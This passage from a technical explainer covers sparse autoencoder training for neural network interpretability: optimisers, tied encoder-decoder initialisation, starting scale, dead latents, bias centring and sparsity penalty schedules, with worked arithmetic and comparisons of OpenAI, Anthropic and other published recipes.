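They evaluated the averaged copy of the weights, while training continued from the ordinary weights. Averaging allowed slightly higher learning rates and added little overhead, so they used it in all their experiments. They found no substantial benefit from tuning the averaging coefficient.

Averaging the weights removes more noise when they fluctuate quickly. Suppose a weight wanders randomly around its best value. If the correlation between its present and future positions fades by 1% per step, averaging with a coefficient of 0.999 leaves about 9% of the variance, but if it fades by only 0.1% per step, averaging leaves half. The weights of rare latents change only when those latents fire, so their errors last longer and averaging probably helps them less.

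The averaged copy also lags behind the ordinary one, which is a drawback while the weights are improving quickly. Gao and colleagues corrected the average for its starting value, much as Adam does, but the averaged SAE was still generally worse in the early steps. So for their fixed-compute runs, they used whichever copy had the lower validation loss.

### Muon and sign-based optimisers

Gao and colleagues expected that better optimisers could greatly improve SAE training. One candidate is Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling every entry separately. It adjusts the matrix of momentum values so that the step is about equally large in every direction the matrix spans. The most common latents may dominate an SAE's gradient, and Muon would then give more weight to the weaker directions.

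*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that Muon significantly outperformed Adam and sometimes converged up to five times faster. The autoencoders were trained on 1,024-dimensional activations from Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, a small open language model. Each took about 15 minutes to train on a single consumer graphics card, with the learning rate held constant after any tuning.

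The result is promising, but it may not carry over to ordinary SAEs, because a bilinear autoencoder's latents are quadratic functions of the input, which changes the optimisation problem. The fivefold speedup is also the best case, and it refers to convergence, not final loss. A poorly chosen learning rate for Adam can account for part of such a gap. A fair test would sweep the learning rate separately for each optimiser on the same TopK or JumpReLU SAE, at more than one width.

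Unlike Muon, sign-based optimisers simplify Adam. They use only the sign of each weight's gradient or momentum, so a weight moves by a fixed distance regardless of the gradient's size. They keep no average of squared gradients, so a long period of inactivity in a latent cannot enlarge its next step.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that binary SAEs, whose latents are either on or off, collapsed almost completely when trained with Adam, leaving nearly all the latents unused. The binary SAEs were therefore trained with schedule-free Signum, a sign-based method that averages the weights instead of decaying the learning rate. Signum was also used for the sparse coders on the larger of the paper's two language models, SmolLM2-1.7B, while most of those on the smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, were trained with Adam.

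The learning rates may have caused some of the collapse. Adam's peak rate for SAEs was 5 × 10⁻³, about 70 times the rate in Gemma Scope, and β₂ was 0.999. If the binary SAEs had the same settings, the first nonzero gradient after a long run of zeros would move each weight by about 0.16. A typical entry of a unit-length column with 512 entries is only 0.044, so a single firing could overwrite what the latent had learned. Signum's steps are sign-based, so its learning rate of 3 × 10⁻³ moves a weight by only that amount per step. Adam with a much lower learning rate or a lower β₂ might also have avoided the collapse.

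## Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose: OpenAI's ablation

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues initialised the SAE's encoder and decoder independently at random, so each latent initially detected one direction and wrote an unrelated one. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic separately switched to tied initialisation, in which each encoder row starts parallel to its own decoder column. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI call it one of two important ingredients for preventing dead latents, along with their AuxK loss.

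### Tied initialisation and tied weights

Tied initialisation sets only the starting weights; from the first training step, the encoder and decoder receive separate gradients and can diverge. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues kept the weights tied throughout training, using one matrix as the decoder and its transpose as the encoder. This halves the number of weights but stops a latent from correcting for overlap between directions.

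Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a token contains only the second, so x = (0.6, 0.8). With tied weights, the latent for the first concept has the encoder row (1, 0) and gets a raw value of 0.6, although its concept is absent. A negative bias could bring this value down to zero, but would also reduce the latent's activation whenever the first concept is present. An untied encoder can learn the row (1, −0.75), which gives 0 on (0.6, 0.8) and 1 on (1, 0), while the decoder column stays at (1, 0).

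The best encoder row therefore usually differs from the decoder column. But at the start of training, the SAE has learned nothing about which directions overlap, so the column is a sensible first guess for the row.

### What matched directions change

A toy example with the activation vector x = (1.2, 1.6) shows the advantage. A latent with encoder row (1, 0) and no bias fires on x with an activation of 1.2. If no latent fires, the squared error is 4. The table shows the error when only this latent fires, for three possible decoder columns.

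| Decoder column | What the latent writes | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), matched | (1.2, 0) | 2.56 |
| (0, 1), unrelated | (0, 1.2) | 1.60 |
| (0, −1), unrelated | (0, −1.2) | 9.28 |

An unrelated column is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way. The average error over the two unrelated columns is 5.44, which is higher than the error with no output at all. In general, a latent with activation f raises the expected squared error by f² if its column is a random unit-length vector, and lowers it by f² if its row and column are matched and have unit length.

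The gradients follow the same pattern. The gradient of the squared error with respect to a latent's activation is −2(w·r), where r is again the reconstruction error. For the column (0, −1), w·r is −2.8, so training pushes the activation down and turns the encoder row away from x. For the matched column, w·r is zero, so training does not push the activation down. The matched column itself does receive a gradient, and the first updates refine its already useful direction by turning it towards the remaining error (0, 1.6), and so towards x.

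When a latent's encoder and decoder directions start out unrelated, its decoder column also turns towards the inputs on which the latent fires. If it turns fast enough, the latent becomes useful. If the activation falls first, the latent drops out of the top k, or below zero in a ReLU SAE, and its gradient vanishes. Consistent with this, *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes dead latents as stuck, though it also looks beyond the training dynamics for the cause. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, as Gao and colleagues measured the effect of matched directions but did not test why they help.

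### OpenAI's ablations

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with about 2 million latents and k = 32 on GPT-2 small to study dead latents. With neither tied initialisation nor AuxK, up to 90% of the latents died. With either or both, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell. They attribute most of the improvement to using both together.

Tied initialisation and AuxK plausibly complement each other because they act at different times. Tied initialisation helps from the first step, while AuxK does nothing for a latent until that latent counts as dead, which takes about 76 steps at OpenAI's usual batch size. Tied initialisation can also help AuxK later, because a latent that has never fired has received no gradient, so its encoder and decoder directions still match when AuxK first selects it.

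AuxK adds about 10% to the compute and has two settings to choose: the number of dead latents it trains on each token (typically 512) and the weight of its loss (typically 1/32). OpenAI found that neither choice mattered much. Tied initialisation adds no compute, and its only setting is the scale.

Tied initialisation also substantially reduced the squared error, which OpenAI measured on SAEs with about 128,000 latents, again using GPT-2 small and k = 32. Part of this reduction probably comes from keeping more latents alive, since Gao and colleagues also found that large numbers of dead latents substantially increased the squared error.

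Both ablations used a single layer of one small language model, and each used a single width. They are still stronger evidence than most SAE training settings have, because they changed only the initialisation and the effect was large. OpenAI also initialised its ReLU baselines with matched encoder and decoder directions, so the initialisation, as well as resampling, may have contributed to the low number of dead latents in those SAEs.

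### Why scaling the encoder made no difference

Gao and colleagues also set the length of the encoder rows so that the first reconstructions were as long as the inputs. This scaling had no effect on the squared error when they used tied initialisation, and slightly increased the error when they didn't.

A calculation suggests that the scaling has almost nothing to correct, because the first reconstruction is already nearly as long as the input x. GPT-2 small's activations are 768-dimensional. Among 131,072 random directions in that space, the 32 closest to a given x are still about 82° from it on average, but their small contributions along x add up. With unit-length rows and columns, the first reconstruction is about 0.58x plus a perpendicular part about three quarters as long as x, which gives a total length 0.96 times that of x.

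The table gives the expected squared error before any training, as a multiple of the error from an output of zero.

| Length of encoder rows | Matched directions | Unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58, PyTorch's default | 0.63 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| Scaled so the output is as long as x | 0.78 | 2.0 |

When the encoder and decoder directions match, the untrained SAE has a lower error than an output of zero at all three encoder row lengths, and the differences between lengths are small enough for training to erase quickly. When the directions are unrelated, a longer encoder row only makes the random output larger. Scaling that output to the length of x gives twice the error of an output of zero, which fits OpenAI's finding that the scaling hurts slightly on its own.

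OpenAI justified the scaling with a limiting case. In an infinitely wide TopK SAE, the k columns closest to x would all be parallel to it, and the untrained SAE would reconstruct x perfectly. Dictionaries approach this limit very slowly as they get wider. With 16 million latents in 768 dimensions, the average angle between x and its k closest columns is still about 80°.

Later work can therefore skip the scaling. The SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) start with encoder entries drawn uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, which gives rows of length 0.58. The decoder is the transpose with its columns normalised to length 1, so it matches the encoder in direction but not in length. Like OpenAI's, these SAEs combine the transpose initialisation with an auxiliary loss for dead latents.

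### The scale problem in ReLU SAEs

Scale matters much more in a ReLU SAE, because about half the latents fire on every token at the start instead of only k. In its April 2024 recipe, Anthropic sets both biases to zero, points the decoder columns in random directions with a fixed length r, and uses the exact transpose as the encoder. The first reconstruction is then

x̂ = Σ ReLU(w_i·x) w_i

Its expected value takes three steps to derive:

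1. Without the ReLU, each latent would contribute (w·x)w. A random column spreads its squared length r² evenly over d dimensions, so the average contribution is (r²/d)x.
2. The ReLU removes every latent with a negative w·x. The columns w and −w are equally likely and would contribute the same vector, (w·x)w, but only one of them fires. The average is therefore halved, to (r²/2d)x.
3. Adding up m latents gives an expected reconstruction of (r²m/2d)x.

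The result holds for every x because only the columns have to be random. The length r is squared because the encoder and the decoder each contribute a factor of r.

With d = 512 and m = 131,072, the factor m/2d is 128. An SAE that starts with unit-length columns would output 128 times its input, and its squared error would be about 16,000 times the error from outputting zero. With columns of length 0.1, the output would be 1.28 times the input.

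The next table shows the size of the first reconstruction, as a multiple of x, for different widths at d = 512. The last column gives the length, √(2d/m), at which the reconstruction would equal x on average.

| Latents | Columns of length 1 | Columns of length 0.1 | Balanced length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 16,384 | 16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.28 | 0.088 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 10.24 | 0.031 |

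Anthropic recommends lengths between 0.05 and 1, depending on d and m, and describes its choice as unprincipled, but the formula gives a principled basis for it. A length of 1 is balanced for a dictionary twice as wide as the activation vector, and a length of 0.05 for one 800 times as wide, a range that covers most SAEs. The length of 0.1 that Anthropic suggests for most cases is balanced at 200 times. This is close to the ratio of 256 in its published runs on the one-layer model, if that model has the same 512 neurons as the one in the 2023 paper.

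The formula also explains a problem Anthropic reported, that the reconstruction loss at initialisation rises with m. At a fixed length of 0.1, widening the dictionary from 131,072 to 1,048,576 latents raises the initial squared error from about 0.09 times to about 85 times the error of outputting zero. Once the reconstruction is much larger than the input, the error grows with the square of the width.

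An oversized reconstruction produces very large gradients in the first steps, and unless they are clipped, they inflate Adam's average of squared gradients. That may be why Anthropic thought better starting weights could make clipping unnecessary.

An SAE can still train successfully from a bad starting scale. OpenAI's ReLU baselines combined unit-length decoder columns with encoder rows of PyTorch's default length. If their biases started near zero, a baseline with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small would have begun with an output about 49 times as large as its input, yet OpenAI trained these baselines successfully without gradient clipping. The starting scale may matter more in dictionaries with millions of latents, where the first output would be hundreds of times too large.

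The Llama Scope SAEs start at exactly the balanced length, although they are TopK SAEs. Llama-3.1-8B has activation vectors of length 4,096, so the SAEs' starting lengths of 0.5 with 32,768 latents and 0.25 with 131,072 both make r²m/2d equal to 1. The formula would apply directly only if the encoder started as the exact transpose of the decoder and every latent with a positive raw value fired. Even so, the match shows that these lengths depend on the dictionary's width and should not be copied unchanged to another dictionary.

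### Removing the width from the starting scale

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe builds the correction into the encoder. Anthropic draws the decoder entries uniformly, which gives columns about 0.58 long, then sets

W_enc = (d/m) W_decᵀ

The factor d/m cancels the width. With zero biases and a plain ReLU, the expected first reconstruction becomes

(d/m) × (r²m/2d) x = (r²/2) x

With columns of this length, r² is about 1/3, so the first reconstruction is about one sixth of the input, whether the SAE has a thousand latents or 10 million. An output that is too small is a mild problem, because its squared error is still lower than that of outputting zero.

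The one-sixth figure is only a guide to the actual recipe, which uses JumpReLU and sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each token. That count does not depend on m either, so the first reconstruction still hardly grows with width.

Anthropic could have removed the dependence on width by shortening the encoder rows and decoder columns equally, as the balanced length does. Because it put the whole correction in the encoder instead, at a given learning rate the decoder columns initially rotate at the same speed at every width, while the encoder rows rotate faster in wider SAEs.

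Anthropic published no ablation of the rule. The derivation shows that the rule fixes the scale problem, but not how much this improves the final loss.

### Models with different inputs and outputs

A transposed decoder makes a good encoder only if the network reconstructs its own input. Transcoders predict a layer's output from its input, so their encoder rows and decoder columns lie in different spaces. If those spaces have different dimensions, the transpose also has the wrong shape. Crosscoders, which are related to SAEs but learn one set of latents for several layers, have the same problem if they read some layers and predict others.

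In these cases, Anthropic draws the encoder separately, with each entry uniform between −1/√m and 1/√m. This also keeps the starting scale independent of the width m. If the input and output have the same dimension and the biases are zero, the expected squared length of the first output is 1/18 of the input's. But the output points in a random direction, so the latents start with no advantage in reconstructing the input.

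Other initialisations can recover some of the benefit. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained Lorsa, a sparse replacement for an attention layer, whose inputs and outputs differ. They gave each attention head its own group of Lorsa units. Each group's encoder started within the main directions of that head's input, and its decoder within the main directions of the head's output. They also copied the head's weights for deciding which tokens to attend to. Together these changes sharply reduced the number of dead units and improved reconstruction, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the starting directions from that of the copied attention weights.

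### Starting inside the space the data occupy

A latent can start with matching encoder and decoder directions and still be of little use, because it will rarely be among the top k if the data hardly vary along that direction. Wang and colleagues found this problem in attention outputs. They measured effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions the data occupy from how evenly their variation is spread. It was about 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs, against about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

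The TopK SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B all had their encoders initialised to the transpose of the decoder. The table shows the share of dead latents in SAEs with 32,768 latents and k = 64.

| Layer | Attention output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 75.7% | 0.06% |
| 15 | 54.7% | 8.0% |
| 23 | 56.7% | 0.09% |

Tied initialisation was thus enough at only some places in the model. OpenAI tested it only on the residual stream, so its ablations could not have shown this variation. The share of dead latents also depended on sparsity. In the residual stream of layer 15, it rose from 8.0% to 45.7% when k fell from 64 to 32.

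Wang and colleagues' remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, adds a projection to the tied start. They use a singular value decomposition of 10 million activation vectors to find the 768 directions, out of 4,096, along which the vectors vary most. They then project random decoder columns onto the space spanned by those directions and set the encoder to the decoder's transpose. Without the projection, a random column has on average only 19% of its squared length in that space.

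On the attention output of layer 15, with k = 50 and 32,768 latents, the results averaged over three seeds were as follows.

| Starting directions | AuxK | Dead latents | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, random | No | 16,144 | 0.334 |
| Tied, random | Yes | 55 | 0.322 |
| Tied, in the main subspace | No | 4 | 0.317 |

The better starting directions helped more than AuxK, without its extra computation during training. In a separate test with 15 seeds per method, their advantage in squared error over AuxK was small, at just under 2%, but far too consistent to be due to chance. A different learning rate might still have helped AuxK more. Wang and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each optimiser, but do not describe a separate sweep for each initialisation.

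Fewer dead latents did not always mean a lower error. On the attention output of layer 7, the subspace start left 5,308 latents dead and AuxK left only 98, but the subspace start had the lower squared error (0.289 versus 0.298). Some of the latents that AuxK revives apparently add little to the reconstruction.

In the widest SAEs, with 1 million latents, the subspace start alone left more dead latents than AuxK. Wang and colleagues therefore combined it with SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates a weight and its momentum only when the gradient is nonzero. The share of dead latents then fell below 1%, compared with 87% for the ordinary TopK SAE, though this result can't be attributed to the initialisation alone.

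Wang and colleagues report only marginal gains from subspace initialisation where the activations have no clear low-rank structure, so there is little reason to expect much from it on a typical residual stream. Early training can also undo it, as in their JumpReLU SAEs, where the latents drifted out of the subspace when very many of them stayed active for a long time.

The same study supports OpenAI's finding about scale. Wang and colleagues searched for the starting column length that gave the lowest initial loss, but the exact length made little difference within a reasonable range. Anthropic's uniform draw gave similar results. Evidence from both groups suggests that, for TopK SAEs, the columns' directions matter much more than their lengths.

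### Starting from data points

Another way to choose useful directions is to copy them from the data. The post *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* tested this on toy data with known true directions. It measured success by mean maximum cosine similarity, which is the cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest dictionary direction, averaged over the true directions. Starting from data gave about 0.65 immediately, while starting from the original orthogonal directions gave less than 0.3.

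Despite this large head start, the best variants reached a similarity of 0.99 at most about 10% sooner. The gain was small because a random sample of data points contains mostly common concepts, so the rare ones, which take longest to learn, get few starting directions. The variants that achieved the speedup were designed to collect rare concepts.

Stevens, in *Training SAEs*, gives a recipe for real activations:

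1. Choose m random data points, one for each latent, and subtract the mean of the data.
2. Blend each with a random vector, as p × (data point) + (1 − p) × (random vector).
3. Use the blended vectors as the encoder rows and their transpose as the decoder.

Subtracting the mean matters because all the starting vectors would otherwise share a large common component. OSU NLP Group's documentation page *Datapoint Initialization* explains that, with this recipe, each latent starts in a region of the input space where it outcompetes the others and so receives a gradient. Data points also lie in the space the data occupy, so starting from them gives the latents much of the benefit of a subspace start without a singular value decomposition.

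According to Stevens, Anthropic uses a blend of p = 0.8 for SAEs and 0.4 for one type of crosscoder. Stevens concludes that no single value suits every case. The effect of p also depends on the lengths of the vectors being blended. Stevens advises scaling the data to an average length of √d, which is 22.6 for d = 512. The random vectors come from Kaiming initialisation, whose standard form for ReLU networks gives them a length of about 1.4. At p = 0.8, the data part would then be about 18 long and the random part 0.28, so the blend would be almost pure data. Even at p = 0.4, the random part would be less than a tenth as long as the data part. For p to set the proportions of the blend, both vectors should have the same length before blending.

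The blended vectors also need rescaling in a ReLU SAE, because using vectors of length 18 for both the encoder and the decoder would make the first reconstruction hundreds of times larger than unit-length vectors would. Stevens reports that starting from data points works in practice but gives no measurements, so the case for it on language models is much weaker than the case for matched directions.

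Matching a latent's encoder and decoder directions is useful whenever the latent is initialised, including when it is reset during training. For each dead latent, the resampling procedure in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) picks a random input and computes the SAE's reconstruction error on it. It sets the new decoder column to that error vector, rescaled to length 1, and the new encoder row to the same vector at a tenth of that length. The latent's decoder then points in the direction of what the SAE missed on one real input, and the short encoder row keeps the latent from disturbing those that already work.

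## Setting the biases at the start: a 2026 study of latents that begin dead

Tied initialisation gives each latent matching encoder and decoder directions, but these help only if the latent fires. A latent whose raw value is negative on every token gets no gradient, so it starts training dead. Elana Simon, Etowah Adams and James Zou studied these latents in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that most of a dictionary can be dead before the first training step, and that a better starting value for the decoder bias usually prevents this.

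TopK SAEs with the same settings had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. To find out why the number varied so much between models, the team examined 454 layers from 19 models of text, images, proteins and genomes. Their standard SAE had 8,192 latents and k = 64.

### The constant part of a raw value

If both biases start at zero, the raw value of latent i is a_i·x, where a_i is its encoder row. Let μ be the average activation vector. Then

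a_i·x = a_i·μ + a_i·(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every token, and only the second depends on what the token contains.

Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent has a weight of −0.01 on the large entry, the constant part of its raw value is −10. If its encoder row has length 1, the varying part has a standard deviation of about 1, so the raw value is almost never above zero. A latent with a weight of +0.01 has a constant part of +10 and fires on every token. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on that entry respond to the content.

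Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviations of the d entries. In the example, with d = 768, γ is about 36.

### How many latents start dead

The share of latents that start dead in a ReLU SAE follows from γ in four steps:

1. The encoder rows start as random directions of length 1. Across latents, the constant part is therefore roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d.
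2. Across tokens, the varying part of a typical latent is also roughly normal, with a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d.
3. In a sample of N tokens, about one token exceeds C of these standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens, C is about 4.26.
4. A latent counts as dead if its constant part is below −C‖σ‖/√d, because no token is then likely to lift it above zero.

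Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the constant part gives

share dead at the start = Φ(−C/γ)

The length of the activation vector cancels out. The share is Φ(−1.42), or about 8%, at γ = 3 and Φ(−0.284), or about 39%, at γ = 15. The share never exceeds 50%, because half the random rows have a positive constant part.

A latent in a TopK SAE must also rank in the top k on at least one token, so the formula becomes Φ(t_k − C/γ), where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/m).

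| γ | Dead at the start, ReLU | Dead at the start, TopK with 8,192 latents and k = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 40 | 46% | 99% |

The TopK formula is an approximation that becomes accurate above a γ of about 3. It implies that wider dictionaries start with more dead latents if k stays the same. With 131,072 latents, the share of dead latents at γ = 3 rises from 84% to 97%. Tied initialisation doesn't change any of these figures, because the encoder rows still point in random directions.

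### Testing the formula

On synthetic data, the share of dead latents rose steadily with γ, whether the team changed the mean or the variation around it. On the 454 real layers, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for ReLU deaths and 0.89 for TopK deaths, where 1 would mean that both rank the layers identically. Layers of the same model resemble one another, so this is weaker evidence than 454 independent cases would be. But the formula has no fitted constants, and the relationship also held within families of models.

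The formula overestimates ReLU deaths when some tokens lie unusually far from the mean, because those tokens activate latents that the formula counts as dead. In one layer of ESM3, a protein model, the largest varying part was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.26.

It is best to rescale every activation vector to the same length before measuring γ, because a few very long vectors can inflate σ and hide the problem. With zero biases, rescaling a vector multiplies all its raw values by the same factor, so it does not affect which latents fire. In GPT-2, rescaling typically raised γ by a factor of 2.5.

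### Why training repairs the damage slowly

A latent that is negative on every token can recover only if the SAE subtracts the decoder bias from its input and that shared bias moves towards μ. Simon and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data by freezing the bias, after which these latents never recovered.

The bias learns slowly when γ is high. After 2 million steps at γ = 20, it had moved about 90% of the way to the mean. At γ = 30 and above, it had moved only 50–70% of the way, and 75–90% of the latents were still dead. One reason is that the live latents learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error that would otherwise push the bias towards the mean.

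Latents whose raw values are positive but never reach the top k recover faster, because the live latents' activations gradually shrink until these latents can enter the top k. This took about 200,000 steps at γ = 20. Some live latents fall below zero during this process and die. AuxK prevents many of these new deaths at moderate γ, but it does not make the bias change faster.

Recovery can be slow because Adam moves each entry of the bias by only about one learning rate per step. In AlphaFold3, the average vector has 384 entries and a length of about 80,000. Even if that length were spread evenly, each entry of the bias would have to move by about 4,100. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, the highest in the team's sweep, this would take about 4 million steps. In the team's run, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the distance after 100,000 steps.

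Recovery time therefore depends on the length of μ as well as on γ. Dividing the whole dataset by a constant, as Anthropic's recipes do, doesn't change γ or the number of latents that start dead, but it can greatly reduce how far the bias has to move.

### Starting the bias at the centre of the data

Starting the decoder bias at μ makes the raw value a_i·(x − μ), which removes the constant part. On ESM3, 83% of latents started dead without this change and almost none did with it. On AlphaFold3, the share fell from 98% to less than 5%. Neither comparison used AuxK.

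The benefit lasted through training. On a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without centring, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centring. The surviving latents were also more useful. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

Centring also makes the learning rate easier to choose. On synthetic data with γ = 40, fewer than 6% of latents were dead in centred SAEs at every learning rate over a hundredfold range. Without centring, more than 84% were dead at all but the highest rate, with or without AuxK.

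A few tokens with extremely long vectors can pull the arithmetic mean far from the rest, so it is not always a reliable estimate of the centre. The geometric median is less affected by these tokens. The two estimates agreed closely on 15 of the 19 models, but on the other four the choice mattered a great deal. The table shows the share of latents dead at the start in one layer of each of those four models.

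| Model | No centring | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (text) | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large (text) | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-B (images) | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (images) | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |

The team needed only 500 tokens to estimate the geometric median, so the better choice costs almost nothing.

Centring failed on the middle layer of Evo1, a genomic model, where 73% of latents still started dead. Only 4 of the 4,096 principal directions of that layer's activations hold 99% of the variance, so latents that point in other directions never reach the top k. Whitening, which rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, prevented these deaths. But it changes the training objective, because errors in directions that originally had little variance count as much as errors in the main ones.

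### How much this matters for language models

The largest effects were in protein, image and genomic models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model in their suite. Some latents started dead, including 33% in one layer of GPT-2, but training could revive them. Centring therefore made little difference to the final number of dead latents on GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of language models.

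The study tested small language models, with at most about 400 million parameters, and small dictionaries. Its results do not rule out a problem in larger models or much wider SAEs.

Centring can still matter on a language model when the learning rate is high. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, trained SAEs with 6,144 latents on GPT-2 small. There γ was 0.904, for which the ReLU formula predicts that about one latent in a million starts dead. Yet at a learning rate of 0.003, 40.7% of the latents were dead after training, and subtracting the mean reduced this to 0.5%.

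These latents must have died during training. Each Adam step can change all 768 of a latent's encoder weights by about the learning rate. If the activation vectors have a large mean, this pushes the latent's raw value in the same direction on every token, and a few large steps can push it below zero everywhere. When Norton raised γ to four and eight times its natural value, at a learning rate of 0.001, most of the latents that ended up dead had started alive, and most of those died within the first 50 steps.

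The tests were small, and Norton cautions about their sparsity penalty. Their learning rate of 0.003 was also 60 times Anthropic's April 2024 default, so the result is better evidence of a safety margin than of a benefit at ordinary learning rates.

### Three rules for the starting biases

Anthropic's 2023 recipe sets the initial decoder bias to the geometric median of the data and subtracts the bias from the input. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI do the same, but compute the median from a sample of the data. Neither team published an ablation of this initialisation, but the results on ModernBERT and DINOv3 now support it, including the use of the median rather than the mean.

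OpenAI's preprocessing also subtracts a mean, but it does not replace this step because it subtracts the average of each vector's own entries, not the average vector. Suppose the data are (5, 1) and (5, 3). The preprocessing subtracts 3 from both entries of the first vector and 4 from both entries of the second, which gives (2, −2) and (1, −1). Their average is (1.5, −1.5), so the data are still off-centre.

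The encoder bias matters less once the decoder bias has centred the input. Gao and colleagues removed the encoder bias from a TopK SAE on GPT-2 small and reached the same squared error at convergence, though training took slightly longer to converge. They suspect that the encoder's learning rate may have affected the comparison.

In April 2024, Anthropic began initialising both biases to zero and stopped subtracting the decoder bias from the input. This is the riskiest of the three rules when γ is high, because the formula for ReLU deaths applies in full and the decoder bias can no longer revive a dead latent, since it doesn't enter the encoder.

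Anthropic nevertheless reported fewer than 1% dead latents at the end of training, counting a latent as dead if it had not fired for 10 million samples. For 10 million samples, C is about 5.2, and the formula predicts 1% dead latents at γ = 2.2. Anthropic's activations therefore probably had a γ below about 2, unless unusual tokens kept more latents alive than the formula predicts. The low death rate shows that zero biases can work on language models, but they may still fail on a layer with a large average vector.

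### Choosing a firing rate for every latent

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe keeps the decoder bias at zero but sets each encoder bias from data. Before training, the team runs a sample of the data through the encoder and chooses each latent's bias so that the latent fires on 10,000/m of the tokens, where m is the number of latents. With 1 million latents, each fires on 1% of tokens, so about 10,000 fire on each token.

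The two latents in the first example have constant parts of −10 and +10. Suppose the varying part of each has a standard deviation of 1 and the JumpReLU threshold is 0.1. For a latent to fire on 1% of tokens, the 99th percentile of its pre-activations must equal the threshold.

| Constant part | 99th percentile before the bias | Encoder bias | Constant part plus bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −7.67 | +7.77 | −2.23 |
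| +10 | 12.33 | −12.23 | −2.23 |

One latent would otherwise have been dead and the other always on. With their new biases, both fire when the varying part exceeds 2.33.

The rule removes the average vector's effect on the encoder for any value of γ. It also corrects for differences in variation, because a latent whose raw value varies little gets a bias that brings it closer to the threshold. Starting at the geometric median does not do this, which is why it was not enough on Evo1.

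However, the rule leaves the mean vector out of the reconstruction. An SAE that outputs zero has 1 + γ² times the squared error of one that always outputs the mean. That ratio is 1.8 at Norton's γ of 0.904 but 226 at γ = 15, where the live latents would probably spend much of their early training reconstructing the mean. Also starting the decoder bias at the mean or geometric median would avoid this, though Anthropic does not report trying it.

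The constant of 10,000 suits only wide dictionaries, and a smaller SAE needs a smaller constant. With 16,384 latents, each would have to fire on 61% of tokens, and with fewer than 10,000 latents the required rate would exceed 100%.

Anthropic thinks the rule is "important for avoiding dead features" but published no ablation of it. The same recipe applies a small penalty that gives inactive latents a gradient, which the team found extremely helpful against dead latents, so we can't tell from its results how much the biases contribute. The argument from γ explains why the rule should prevent deaths at the start, but not why 10,000 is the right number. A finished SAE typically has only 20 to 200 active latents per token, so the sparsity penalty has to turn off most of the initial 10,000 during training.

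## Raising the sparsity penalty gradually: Anthropic's January 2025 recipe

Well-chosen starting biases make every latent fire at the beginning of training, but the sparsity penalty can soon stop many of them from firing. Most recipes with a penalty therefore start the sparsity coefficient λ at zero and raise it gradually. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe raised λ over the first 5% of training, and its January 2025 recipe raises it over the whole run.

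### How the penalty silences a latent

In February 2024, Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan at Anthropic proposed an explanation for the almost silent latents in the 2023 SAEs and their shared encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret. These latents put nearly all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Because the 2023 SAEs subtract the decoder bias from the input, each of these neurons gives the encoder almost the same nonzero value on every token, so a weight on it acts like a bias. For example, if the value is −0.1, a weight of 0.5 lowers the latent's pre-activation by 0.05 on every token. Whenever training lowers a latent's activation, it adjusts these weights in the same direction, which explains why the silent latents look alike.

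The team hypothesises that these latents share a direction because the L1 penalty killed them before they learned a useful decoder column, a problem they call "a constant struggle when training sparse autoencoders".

The gradient of a single ReLU latent shows how this happens. Let w be its decoder column, with length 1, f its activation on one token, and r₀ the error that the other latents leave. The gradient of the loss with respect to f is

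2f − 2(w·r₀) + λ

Training lowers f whenever this is positive. The penalty adds λ, so it always pushes an active latent down. The reconstruction term raises f only if w·r₀ is greater than f, meaning the column points towards the remaining error and the latent does not yet contribute enough. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best activation, w·r₀ − λ/2, or zero if that is negative.

The table applies this to the toy activation vector x = (1.2, 1.6), with no other latents active, so r₀ = x.

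| Decoder column | w·r₀ | Best activation, λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.40 |
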